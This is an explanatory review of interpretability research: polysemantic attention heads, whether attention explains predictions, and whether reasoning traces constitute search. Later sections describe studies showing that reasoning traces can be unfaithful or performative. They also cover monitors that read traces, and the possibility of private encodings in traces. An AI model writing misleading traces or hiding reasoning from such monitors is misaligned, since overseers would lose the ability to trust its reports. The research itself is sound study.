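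Induction, though, is an operation that works on any subject matter. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for examining heads across large amounts of text and apply it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. They found induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers respond to looser matches, such as a word and its translation, a word and its opposite, "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

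In a poem, one of these heads attended from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". Luger and colleagues traced the match to features for an "ee" sound at the end of a line. The head then copied the line break. Only the attention pattern was unusual, and the copying worked as it does in a literal induction head. Someone who saw only this example might conclude that the head specializes in poetry.

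### One head with several jobs

Earlier research on how Haiku 3.5 breaks lines had identified a head that attends from one line break to the previous one and helps compute the width of a line. When Luger and colleagues ran ordinary text through the model, they found two other behaviours in the same head. The tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". It also connects the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples they examined.

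The team then checked whether the jobs were also distinct inside the head. The queries, keys and outputs for the three kinds of token pair formed separate clusters. The team treats such clusters as a source of hypotheses and says a more direct test would be to split the head into three and show that the parts together reproduce the original. Even the job with years was hard to describe. The head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention maps nor the feature analysis had shown.

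An attention head can do unrelated jobs without mixing them up because its output is a whole vector. It can write information about years in one direction and line width in another, and later layers can read them separately. A single neuron writes in only one direction, so other neurons have to help distinguish its meanings. This is why a head can be polysemantic without superposition, as Luger and colleagues point out.

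They also examined a head that earlier work had linked to answering multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head seemed to attend to content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat, such as an answer, a sentiment label or a speaker in a dialogue. Their best guess is that the head does one general job, but they have no description of it precise enough to test across all text.

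One head attends most to the city that doesn't belong in a list. The team wrote 185 sentences, each saying that five cities were in the same country when one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name most strongly to the foreign city. A head with no preference would do this about 20% of the time.

The mechanism is also fairly clear. Before the head processes them, the vectors of a country and its own cities are somewhat similar (0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1). The head's matrices turn them into queries and keys with an average similarity of −0.47, compared with about zero for foreign cities. The head therefore attends less to a country's own cities, which leaves more attention for the foreign city.

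A natural name for the head, "odd-one-out head", would predict its behavior almost perfectly on the test sentences but much less well on ordinary text. Some of the head's examples from ordinary text had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. The team believes it has isolated only part of what the head does with places.

In the researchers' experience, a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour on all text. They studied only a few heads, chosen for looking interesting, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common multipurpose heads are, although they found the one with three functions without much searching.

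Teaching examples can hide this problem because they fix in advance what each head receives. In Purdue University's example, the first two entries of each vector carry the features of "cat" and "sat", and the last two carry those of "The" and "down". One head gets the first pair and the other gets the second, so they produce different patterns. The notebook does explain that trained models learn their own combinations of entries.

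*Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (2019) provides evidence against the idea that each head has access to only one aspect of a word. In transformers trained to solve mathematics problems, the researchers used a simple linear formula to reconstruct a token's full vector from the value vector that one head computes for it, and recovered nearly all the information. These models were small and specialized, and as with a probe, the model may not use everything that the formula recovers.

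### One job across several heads

In 2019, researchers studying translation models and early language models found that they could remove many heads, sometimes most of them, with little loss of quality. One group concluded that most of the heads' contribution came from a few specialized ones. These findings fit the description of heads as perspectives reasonably well, but only if most of the perspectives are unnecessary.

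In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each head a setting from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on) and adjusted the settings to improve the model's predictions on a task. They did this twice, once with slight pressure towards 1 and once towards 0. A head that stays on despite pressure to switch off helps with the task, and one that stays off despite pressure to switch on interferes with it. A head that follows the pressure both times is irrelevant to the task.

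By this measure, 63% of heads were irrelevant to a set of grammar tasks, 65% to commonsense questions, and 39% to mathematics.

Nam and colleagues then repeated the procedure ten times from different random starting points, which directly tests the idea of a grammar head. Depending on the model, 68% to 73% of heads helped with grammar in at least one run, but only 0.7% to 1.5% helped in all ten. Apparently, many different sets of heads are each sufficient for the grammar tasks, and whether a particular head matters depends on which others are active. Mathematics was more consistent, with 18% to 38% of heads helping in every run.

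Groups of heads can still have separable functions. The team looked for dial settings that would stop a model from working out a task from examples but leave it able to follow a written instruction, and for settings that would do the opposite. They tested these on a task the settings had not been fitted to, turning singular nouns into plurals. With one setting, accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%, while accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92%. The opposite setting was less selective, reducing accuracy with examples to 0% but also accuracy with instructions to 21%.

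Specialization by language, which had the clearest evidence among experts, has been studied less carefully in heads. In *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, Naufil (2026) switched off heads one at a time in the last 12 layers of a multilingual model and asked it the same 500 questions in English and Hindi. Some heads affected only one language, some both and some neither. Some of the apparent specialists could be noise, because the study covered 384 heads and did not report how much the scores vary by chance.

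He and colleagues suggest that single heads are so hard to label because attention is in superposition, much as features can share neurons. One head contains parts of several simple operations, which they call attention units, and one unit may be spread over several heads.

To find the units, they trained a replacement for each attention layer, called Lorsa, to reproduce the original layer's output. In Pythia-160M, it replaces the 12 heads of a layer with about 6,000 much smaller ones. Each can write in only one direction, and the model uses just 64 of them per token.

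Many of the resulting units are very narrow. When a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, processes "36+62=", three units retrieve the number 36. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and another to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three. A few units come closer to a perspective in the popular sense, such as one that attends from all later words in a sentence back to words about the presidency.

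He and colleagues give two figures for the share of units spread over several heads. In the main text, they put it at about 25%. In the appendix, they count how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of each unit in Pythia-160M. By that measure, about half of the units need more than one head, with a quarter needing two and another quarter needing three or more. The 25% may refer only to units that need three or more, but they do not say so.

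Luger and colleagues, who were aware of Lorsa, wrote a year later that they know of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real language model. The two papers seem to use different standards. One of Lorsa's units performs induction only for the word "you" and is split almost equally between two original heads, but both are induction heads, so each makes sense on its own. Luger and colleagues are looking for a behaviour that is hard to understand from any single head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together.

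They also note that Lorsa splits a broad operation such as induction into many units because each unit writes in one direction. Some of the spreading may therefore come from the method. Korznikov and colleagues showed that sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to Lorsa, can reproduce a model's activity well without finding its true parts. I would treat the 25% and 50% figures as describing Lorsa's units, and only tentatively as describing the model.

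### Why use many heads at all?

If heads don't offer separate perspectives, models must work better with many heads for some other reason. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) gives one that holds even when each token needs to attend to only one other token.

Suppose a layer has to link each of 1,000 words to one partner. The words' vectors have fewer than 1,000 entries, so they overlap, and a query that matches the right partner also slightly matches many wrong ones. This interference grows with the number of links a head handles. Dividing the same total number of key entries among several smaller heads leaves each head with fewer links, which reduces the interference.

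The benefit of using several heads depends on a step, such as softmax, that suppresses weak matches. If the model just added up the raw scores from all the heads, the heads would be equivalent to one large head.

For an idealized version of a single layer, Adler finds that the total number of key entries required, across all heads, grows roughly in proportion to:

number of links × log(number of words) / entries in a word's vector

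Doubling the number of links roughly doubles the number of key entries needed. Using several heads still helped when Adler trained a complete one-layer transformer, with token vectors from GPT-2, on a task with a single correct target for each query.

The original transformer results fit this account and the perspectives story equally well. Vaswani and colleagues varied the number of heads while keeping computation constant, and measured translation quality in BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. The score rose from 24.9 with one head to 25.8 with eight or sixteen, then fell to 25.4 with thirty-two.

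Adler interprets the pruning results in the same way. A model with more capacity than it needs can lose many heads, and copies of an important link in several heads can reduce noise. This does not rule out specialized heads, and the theory covers only one layer. But it means the success of models with many heads is not evidence that each head has its own perspective.

### Reading a heatmap as the model's reasons

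An attention heatmap colours each word by the weight it receives. In 2019, researchers argued about whether the brightest words are the reasons for the model's output.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) describe a program that classified a film review as negative and put much of its attention on the word "waste". They constructed different attention weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the prediction stayed effectively the same. Across a range of tasks, attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance.

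In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each review, without showing that any trained model would produce the altered weights. The average review in the collection had 179 words and the output was a single number, so it was easy to find other weights that gave the same result. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to produce alternative weights, these differed less from the original weights than Jain and Wallace's had.

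Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the weights to a simpler program that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, its F1 score (out of 1) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. They concluded that attention can provide an explanation of a prediction, but not the only possible one.

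Both papers tested older recurrent networks with one attention layer, so neither settles the question for language models with hundreds of heads. Kadem and Zheng's review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), describes how researchers have since relied more on switching heads off. It stresses the difference between a plausible explanation, which matches what people expect, and a faithful one, which correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model.

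Heatmaps of large language models can also mislead because earlier layers have already moved information between positions. Luger and colleagues found an example in a text about a trip to Zambia that also mentioned Ivory Coast. At "Ivory", their odd-one-out head put a weight of 0.87 on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". The odd-one-out head was apparently contrasting Ivory Coast with Zambia, though on a heatmap its attention to "a" looks like a mistake. When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08, compared with a median of 0.27 for 51 other African countries.

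Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications, and an auditor checks an attention heatmap to see whether the model relies on the applicant's postcode. The model could rely on the postcode even if its weight is low, since an earlier head could have copied the information to a nearby comma. A high weight wouldn't prove reliance either, because it shows which token a head attends to, not what the head copies from it. Many heads also put most of their weight on the first token of a text, whatever it is. The auditor would learn more by changing only the postcode and checking whether the decision changes.

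### Grading the perspectives story

The idea that heads are different perspectives is partly right about why heads differ. Heads in the same layer learn different patterns, and induction heads show that some of these patterns are stable and affect the output. But the idea is an unreliable guide to what a particular head does. The line-width head had two other functions that the original task did not reveal, and almost no head was consistently necessary for grammar. Most of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by current standards, so heads in the leading models could be easier or harder to label.

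The story causes the most trouble when someone labels a head based on a few examples and then acts on the label. Removing a "toxicity head" carries much the same risks as deleting a "chemistry expert". Intervening on groups of heads can still be useful. Kadem and Zheng describe work in which researchers reduced toxic output by suppressing a selected set of heads, which worked better than suppressing heads at random.

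## Reasoning as search: what traces and internal measurements show

The idea that reasoning is search is about the whole model, rather than parts of it such as experts or attention heads. According to this explanation, as the model writes a reasoning trace, which may run to thousands of tokens, it tries one approach, finds that it fails, backs out and tries another until something works. The idea is easy to believe because traces often contain sentences like "Wait, that can't be right" and "Let me try something else".

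Researchers have described problem solving as search since the 1950s, and the word has an exact meaning in computer science. A model's text can resemble a search without meeting that definition, and a product can search even if the model inside it doesn't.

### What counts as a search

*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) gives the standard definition of search. A search problem has a starting state, a function that lists the moves available from any state, and a test for whether a state is a solution. A search program keeps a frontier, which is a record of the states it has reached but not yet explored, and follows a rule for choosing which to explore next. Many programs add an evaluation, which estimates how promising each state is. When a branch fails, the program goes back by taking another state from the frontier.

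One puzzle is to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each number once. A state is the set of numbers still available, and a move replaces two of them with their sum, difference, product or quotient. There are 36 possible first moves, because there are six ways to pick two numbers and each pair allows six results, since order matters in subtraction and division. The second step has 18 possible moves and the third has six, so there are 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences. Two solutions are (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) and 4 × (9 + 10 − 13).

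Suppose a program begins with 4 + 9 = 13. This leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24, so the program discards this branch and takes the next of the 35 other first moves on the frontier. It never explores the same branch twice, and if it empties the frontier without reaching 24, the puzzle has no solution.

A language model that writes a single line of text might also begin with 4 + 9 = 13, then write that this doesn't work and try 13 − 9 = 4. This looks like the same process, but the text lists the other 34 moves only if the model has written them out. Nothing stops the model from repeating a failed move or giving up with most of the moves untried.

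People who call reasoning a search may be making any of three claims:

- A program outside the model searches, and uses the model to suggest or judge steps.
- The written trace explores alternatives and backtracks.
- The network searches internally, whatever it writes.

### Searches run by a program outside the model

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a program of the first kind and tested it on puzzles like this one. At each of the three steps, the program prompts the model to propose moves. It then prompts the model three times for each result to rate whether 24 is still reachable, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and keeps the five best-rated states. With the GPT-4 of May 2023, the program solved 74% of 100 fairly hard puzzles. When GPT-4 wrote out a single chain of steps instead, it solved 4%, and about 60% of those chains had already failed at the first step.

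A version that kept one state per step instead of five still solved 45% of the problems. More than half of the improvement therefore came from proposing and rating several moves before choosing, and the rest came from keeping more than one state. Even the five-state version never returns to an earlier state, because it permanently drops the lower-rated ones. For crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a version that returns to an earlier state when a branch looks hopeless.

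All this takes a lot of computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates about 70 states per puzzle and four model calls per state, or roughly 280 calls per puzzle.

Repeated sampling is a simpler method in which a program collects many complete attempts and tests each one. Sampling 100 single chains per puzzle solved 49% of the puzzles when a checker recognised correct answers. Without the checker, taking the most common of the 100 answers solved only 9%. Repeated sampling is a search only in a loose sense, because it has a test for solutions but no frontier of partial solutions to extend, and no attempt can use what an earlier one found.

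As Sharon describes systems like Tree of Thoughts, the outside program holds the search frontier and decides what to explore. The model supplies suggestions and ratings but keeps nothing between calls. Systems that wrap a model in an outside procedure remain common. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the "refinement loop", an iterative procedure that runs separately on each task, the defining theme of the 2025 abstract reasoning competition.

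### The guesses about o1 and o3

OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024 and chose not to show users its raw traces, so outsiders had to guess how it worked. On the day of the release, Jason Rute called the approach "very reminiscent" of automated theorem proving, which combines search with reinforcement learning, on a forum for users of the proof assistant Lean (Rute and Topaz, 2024). ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) more cautiously described o1 as trained to emulate reasoning and given extra time to generate and refine tokens.

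François Chollet made a more specific guess in December, after analysing a preview of o3, the next model in the series. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he wrote that outsiders could "only speculate" about the details, but suggested that o3 searched over possible chains of thought, presumably with a second model judging them. He thought this might resemble AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore many continuations of a move and spend more effort on the promising ones.

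By the end, the same article stated without a hedge that o3 worked "via a form of LLM-guided natural language program search". Simon Willison, a software developer whose writing is widely read, quoted the speculation and said it reminded him of a brute-force chess computer.

Chollet's main evidence was the number of tokens o3 used. He argued that a single task could take tens of millions because the search had to explore an enormous number of paths. The published figures suggest a simpler explanation, that o3 sampled each task many times. On 100 private tasks, it used 33.5 million tokens with six samples per task and 5.7 billion with 1,024, or about 56,000 tokens per sample in both cases. The score rose from 75.7% to 87.5% with more samples of the same length. On 400 public tasks, the samples in the larger run were only about half as long as those in the smaller one.

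Repeated sampling would produce this pattern. A tree search could still have happened within each sample, and the article doesn't explain how OpenAI picked an answer from the 1,024 samples. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI said it had trained this o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks but gave no further details. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version. These statements neither confirm nor rule out a tree search.

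A competitor's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is more informative. It describes an open model that scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, compared with 79.2% for o1. The researchers trained the model, R1, mainly by rewarding correct final answers, and it writes its trace as one continuous text.

The DeepSeek team had also tried Monte Carlo tree search and listed it among their unsuccessful attempts. They had the model break its answers into steps, and used a second model to estimate the value of each partial answer and guide the search. There are exponentially more possible continuations in language than in chess, so they limited how far each partial answer could branch, and the search sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. The second model was also hard to train well enough to keep improving the first.

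The report shows that a model can match o1 without tree search, but not that OpenAI built o1 that way. The team cautioned that their failure with tree search didn't prove the method unworkable, and wrote that it can still help a finished model. *DeepSearch* (2025) has since built a modified Monte Carlo tree search into reinforcement learning. It compares unexplored states across the whole tree, whereas the usual method works down from the root each time.

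### How thoroughly traces explore

R1's traces look much as the popular explanation predicts. Guo and colleagues report that the model learned to check its steps, backtrack and explore other approaches when a first attempt failed. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens for easy problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. It solved 61.8% of the problems with an average of 8,793 tokens, compared with 24.7% and 711 tokens for GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training.

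GPT-4o's score barely rose when the team took the most common of 16 answers, even though this used more tokens in total than R1 used. The team thinks this is because separate samples can't build on each other, while later parts of a trace can correct earlier ones. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that backtracking is useful, but the result is consistent with it.

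Running R1 several times on the same problem improves its results, which suggests that a single trace is not a thorough search. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 79.8% to 86.7% with majority voting, and at least one of 64 attempts was correct for 90% of the problems. The R1 team acknowledges that traces are sometimes not thorough or get trapped in a wrong line of reasoning.

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested exploration more directly, with a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. R1 came close to human performance and repeated old combinations less often than models without reasoning training. But it was worse than people or o1 at choosing new combinations, and tried more that failed.

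Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, argue that current models write one step after another without looking ahead. In one experiment, a larger model chose only the first token of each step, such as "Wait" or "So", and a smaller model wrote the rest. These first tokens made up 2.9% of the text, yet accuracy rose by 6.2% on average.

They then built a program that pauses the model at each paragraph break, tries a short list of opening words, and scores each one for its likely success and progress. Two small models gained 4.0 and 3.5 percentage points in average accuracy, and their traces became about 22% shorter. The gains are uncertain because one of the four tests seems to have only 40 problems, judging by its scores, which move in steps of 2.5 points. Still, such a shallow search from outside should have added little if the models were already searching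 well over ways to proceed.

### Whether the answer comes before the reasoning

A trace could also describe a search that had no effect on the answer. Kadem and Zheng's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations applies here too, because a trace can describe a valid route to the answer that isn't the one the model took.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that many traces are unfaithful. Models leave out factors that influenced their answers and sometimes disregard details they wrote themselves. Researchers have also trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer accurately. Some evidence conflicts with this view, including a study that found that models' explanations of their own answers help people predict what the models will do.

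*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured when the answer becomes available during traces from R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The multiple-choice questions came from a corrected version of MMLU, which mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

They predicted each model's final answer from partial traces in three ways. They used a probe to read the model's internal activity, forced an answer by cutting off the trace and making the model respond immediately, and had another language model, the monitor, read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the text had reached.

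On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could name an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. For R1, the rates at which the probe and the monitor gained accuracy differed by 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the contrast between the benchmarks was smaller, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

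In one MMLU trace, R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant, then went through the four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% before the trace began and never changed. In another trace, about Python, the probe first favoured an answer that was right for Python 2. It switched when the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of trace performative. That may be too strong, because a model may be checking a good first guess, and the answer stays the same if the check confirms it. The best evidence against this objection is that the team could end R1's traces as soon as the probe was 95% confident, saving 68% of the tokens on MMLU while keeping 97% of the original accuracy. Most of the later text on these questions was evidently not correcting errors.

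Backtracking, however, seems to reflect real uncertainty. The team compared MMLU traces in which the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout with all the others. Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in the confident traces and 4.5% in the rest. According to the paper's abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" when the probe's prediction shifts a lot, but this result is weaker, because they were still a little under half as common in the confident traces as in the others.

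Written reconsiderations also don't consistently follow shifts in the probe's prediction. For R1 on MMLU, they were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift as at other times. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the written change tended to come before the shift. The results also depended heavily on how the team defined a shift and how many steps they counted. Readers can take "wait" as a sign that the model was less certain, but they can't use it to tell when the model's answer changed.

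Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of a trace. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed in only 32% of cases on average, and the model wrote another 760 tokens after the last change.

The average hides large differences between tasks. When the model had to choose a software tool, its first forced answer stayed the same throughout the trace in about 98% of cases. On mathematics problems with numerical answers, this happened in only 19% of cases, or 24% if brief changes don't count. The 32% figure is low partly because the sample had 1,000 examples of tool choice and 500 of mathematics. The title is misleading for mathematics, where people most often describe reasoning as search, because the answer usually changed during the trace.

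The 760 tokens are also weaker evidence than they seem. Any process that ends has a last change of answer, and a person who solves the puzzle of 24 on the fifth try and then checks the arithmetic also writes something after that change. On harder tests, including AIME 2026, between 32% and 67% of the tokens came after the last change. Datta and colleagues found that a probe could cut about 500 tokens per question with less than a 2% loss of accuracy, so some of this text was unnecessary. But they studied small models and caution that larger ones with much longer traces may behave differently.

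Together, the two studies suggest that on easy questions a trace often adds little to an answer the model could already have given, while on hard questions the model tends to reach its answer as it writes the trace. Arguments that safety teams can monitor models by reading their traces depend on this difference.

### Traces as working state

Levy and colleagues propose another way to understand the trace. They ask you to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, you can read the board, think, and add one word. You would write down what you needed to continue, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out most of your thinking, so an observer could easily misread the board.

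When a language model generates text, only the written tokens carry new information from one step to the next. The software also stores internal vectors from earlier tokens to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the text.

The Catalan numbers show how such tokens can be necessary without being an explanation. They begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each one after the first can be calculated from all the numbers before it. To get 42, a program multiplies the first number by the fifth, the second by the fourth and so on, then adds the products: 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14. The program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, but that list doesn't show the method. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the number back. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and the program would work just as well.

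By analogy, "I need to reconsider this approach" might serve some purpose in the model's computation other than the one its words suggest, but Levy and colleagues don't show that models use such codes. On GPQA-Diamond, the monitor could use only the ordinary meaning of R1's text, and its accuracy rose at nearly the same pace as the probe's. So on hard questions, at least, the plain meaning of a trace seems to carry much of the relevant information.

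The idea of working state still helps explain how a trace can support a search. If the model writes down a failed attempt, it can use that record when generating later tokens to avoid the same mistake. It can also write down a frontier, which is the set of options it hasn't yet tried. If it doesn't, information about those options could persist only in the internal vectors, where someone reading the trace would not see it.

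### Why hard problems need written steps

The best theoretical argument for linking reasoning to search comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define search as a sequence of states:

s(1) = f(1)(x), s(2) = f(2)(s(1)), and so on until H(x, s(k)) = 1

Here x is the problem, each f is a step and H is a test for when to stop. In a search, the next step and the number of steps both depend on the results so far.

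A transformer uses the same number of steps to produce every token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, runs through 48 layers whether a puzzle has four numbers or forty. The number of possible move sequences, however, grows quickly, from 3,888 with four numbers to about 21 million with six. Theorists have shown that fixed-depth networks of this kind can perform only a limited class of computations, and they don't expect that class to include problems that need more successive steps as the input grows.

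Writing out intermediate results removes the limit, because each token gives the model another pass through its layers, with the earlier results available in the text. In an idealised setting, a transformer allowed to write t tokens can carry out any computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

The argument explains why longer traces can help with harder problems, but it doesn't show whether models use them to search. Adding up a longer column of numbers takes more steps, yet there are no alternatives to explore. It would arguably still count as search under Nwadike and colleagues' definition, because each step depends on the last result and the process stops when the column ends. Their definition doesn't require a record of unexplored options. Much of the disagreement about whether reasoning is search is about whether to require such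 a record.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, show how a trace can help without any backtracking. They treat answering as a choice among N possible answers, and derive an estimate of how the error grows:

- answering directly: c × N^(2/d)
- answering in n steps with m options each: c × n × m^(2/d)

Here d is roughly the number of independent ways in which inputs vary, and c depends on the amount of training data. With d = 3 and 10,000 possible answers, answering directly gives 464c. Making four successive choices among ten options also allows 10,000 answers, but gives only about 19c. The model follows a single path without backtracking, and it gains only because each choice is easier.

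Dividing the problem into smaller steps eventually stops helping. About 13 choices between two options would give 21c, slightly worse than four choices among ten. For d = 3, the best number of options per step is about 4.5. Nadgir and colleagues assume equal amounts of training data for every answer and treat the steps as similar tasks, so no one should base settings on the exact numbers. But their account explains why longer traces can improve answers up to a point and then make them worse, as some experiments have found.

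### Search inside the network

The clearest evidence of something like an internal search comes from *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026), which studied Huginn-0125, an unusual model with 3.5 billion parameters. The model passes its internal vectors through the same four layers repeatedly, so it can vary its number of steps without writing a trace. Its developers trained it with different numbers of repetitions, so researchers can stop it after any repetition and read off the answer it would give at that point.

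Cui and Ye gave the model 260 four-choice questions, each with the answers in 25 orders, and tracked the probability of each answer over 30 repetitions. They counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three repetitions in a row, and a different answer later led for at least three in a row and was still ahead at the end. This happened in 32% of cases.

When asked what starfish are classified as, for example, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to the correct "echinoderm". In 72% of the cases where the model backtracked, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give about 33%.

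The model was also 34% more accurate when it backtracked. Its final answer was correct in 52% of those cases, so if the 34% is a relative difference, it was correct in about 39% of the others. This doesn't show that backtracking caused the difference, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of questions. A better test would be to prevent backtracking and check whether accuracy falls.

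Cui and Ye varied the difficulty of multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities took 54% more repetitions to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When no option was correct, the model remained uncertain throughout. It evidently does more work when the choice is harder, but so would any process that gradually weighs evidence.

The strict definition of search requires more than this. The question supplied all four options, so the model didn't have to generate states or moves. Changing probabilities are also not a record of unexplored branches. The results do show that a network can revise its leading answer without writing anything. Cui and Ye suggest that ordinary reasoning models might do something similar internally while writing their traces, but they tested only this one small model.

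### Grading the three claims

When a system includes an outside program that searches, it is accurate to say that the program searches. Removing the program while keeping the same GPT-4 reduced the success rate from 74% to 4%. Only the developer's documentation or code can establish whether a product contains such a program, because good answers and long traces are not enough to show it.

The claim that traces explore and backtrack is partly right. It describes the text well, and on hard problems the text often contributes to the answer. The claim is misleading for easy questions, and the exploration is less systematic than it suggests. Most of the measurements come from open models that are now well behind the best ones, and the best models' traces may be more thorough.

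The claim that the network searches internally is unproven. Huginn-0125 shows that internal revision is possible, and the complexity argument implies a limit on how much a standard transformer can do before it writes a token. No experiment described here found an internal search frontier or tested the effect of disabling one.

The inference most likely to go wrong is that a problem has no solution because the model failed to find one. Suppose a hospital asks a model whether any staff rota satisfies a list of twenty rules. The model writes several pages, tries some arrangements and concludes that no such rota exists. That conclusion would be justified if a program had searched every possibility, but a trace shows only that the model stopped looking. Even Tree of Thoughts can discard the branch that held the solution. Sharon describes a safer design, in which the model translates the problem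 into a formal language and a conventional planning program searches for a solution.

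## Autocomplete, lookup and a removable safety filter: stories about the whole model

The remaining folk explanations describe a language model as a whole, and people often use them to settle arguments. They say "it's just autocomplete" to argue that we should expect little from a model, "it just copies" to justify suing its developer, and "the safety part is just a filter" to suggest that there is a different model underneath. Each explanation starts from something true about training or storage, but people draw conclusions that don't follow from it.

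### What next-token training leaves open

Among the slogans that Lin collects are "glorified autocomplete" and "just next-token predictors". Much of this is accurate, since pretraining reduces a loss that depends only on next-token probabilities:

loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Suppose the text is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin". If the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. At 0.9 it adds only 0.11. The formula doesn't depend on how the network arrives at the probability, so a network that had stored the sentence could get the same score as one that first worked out the state.

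A model that writes one token at a time can still prepare for later ones. The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a model that predicts every token well must account for how texts tend to develop. Attention also lets the model reuse what it computed at earlier tokens.

Comparing a language model to a phone keyboard implies more than that the model was trained to predict the next word. It also implies that the model chooses each word only to fit the words before it, without preparing for what comes next, and that it answers questions by direct association. Researchers can test both claims by looking inside a model.

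### Three computations inside Claude Haiku 3.5

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude Haiku 3.5, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer, and kept the most important links in a graph. Because the graph describes the second network, they treated it as a hypothesis about the original model and tested it by changing features there.

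One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model completed the prompt with other state capitals.

The team then replaced the Texas features with California features found using a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A stored sentence linking Dallas to Austin would not produce this result, so the state must have been a separate step. But alongside this two-step route, the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which is the kind of association the autocomplete story predicts.

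The team also asked the model for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The team had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The planned word also influenced the words before it, including "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. In a random sample of 25 other poems, the team activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. The model was clearly preparing for a word it had not yet reached, although two candidate words are far from a search frontier.

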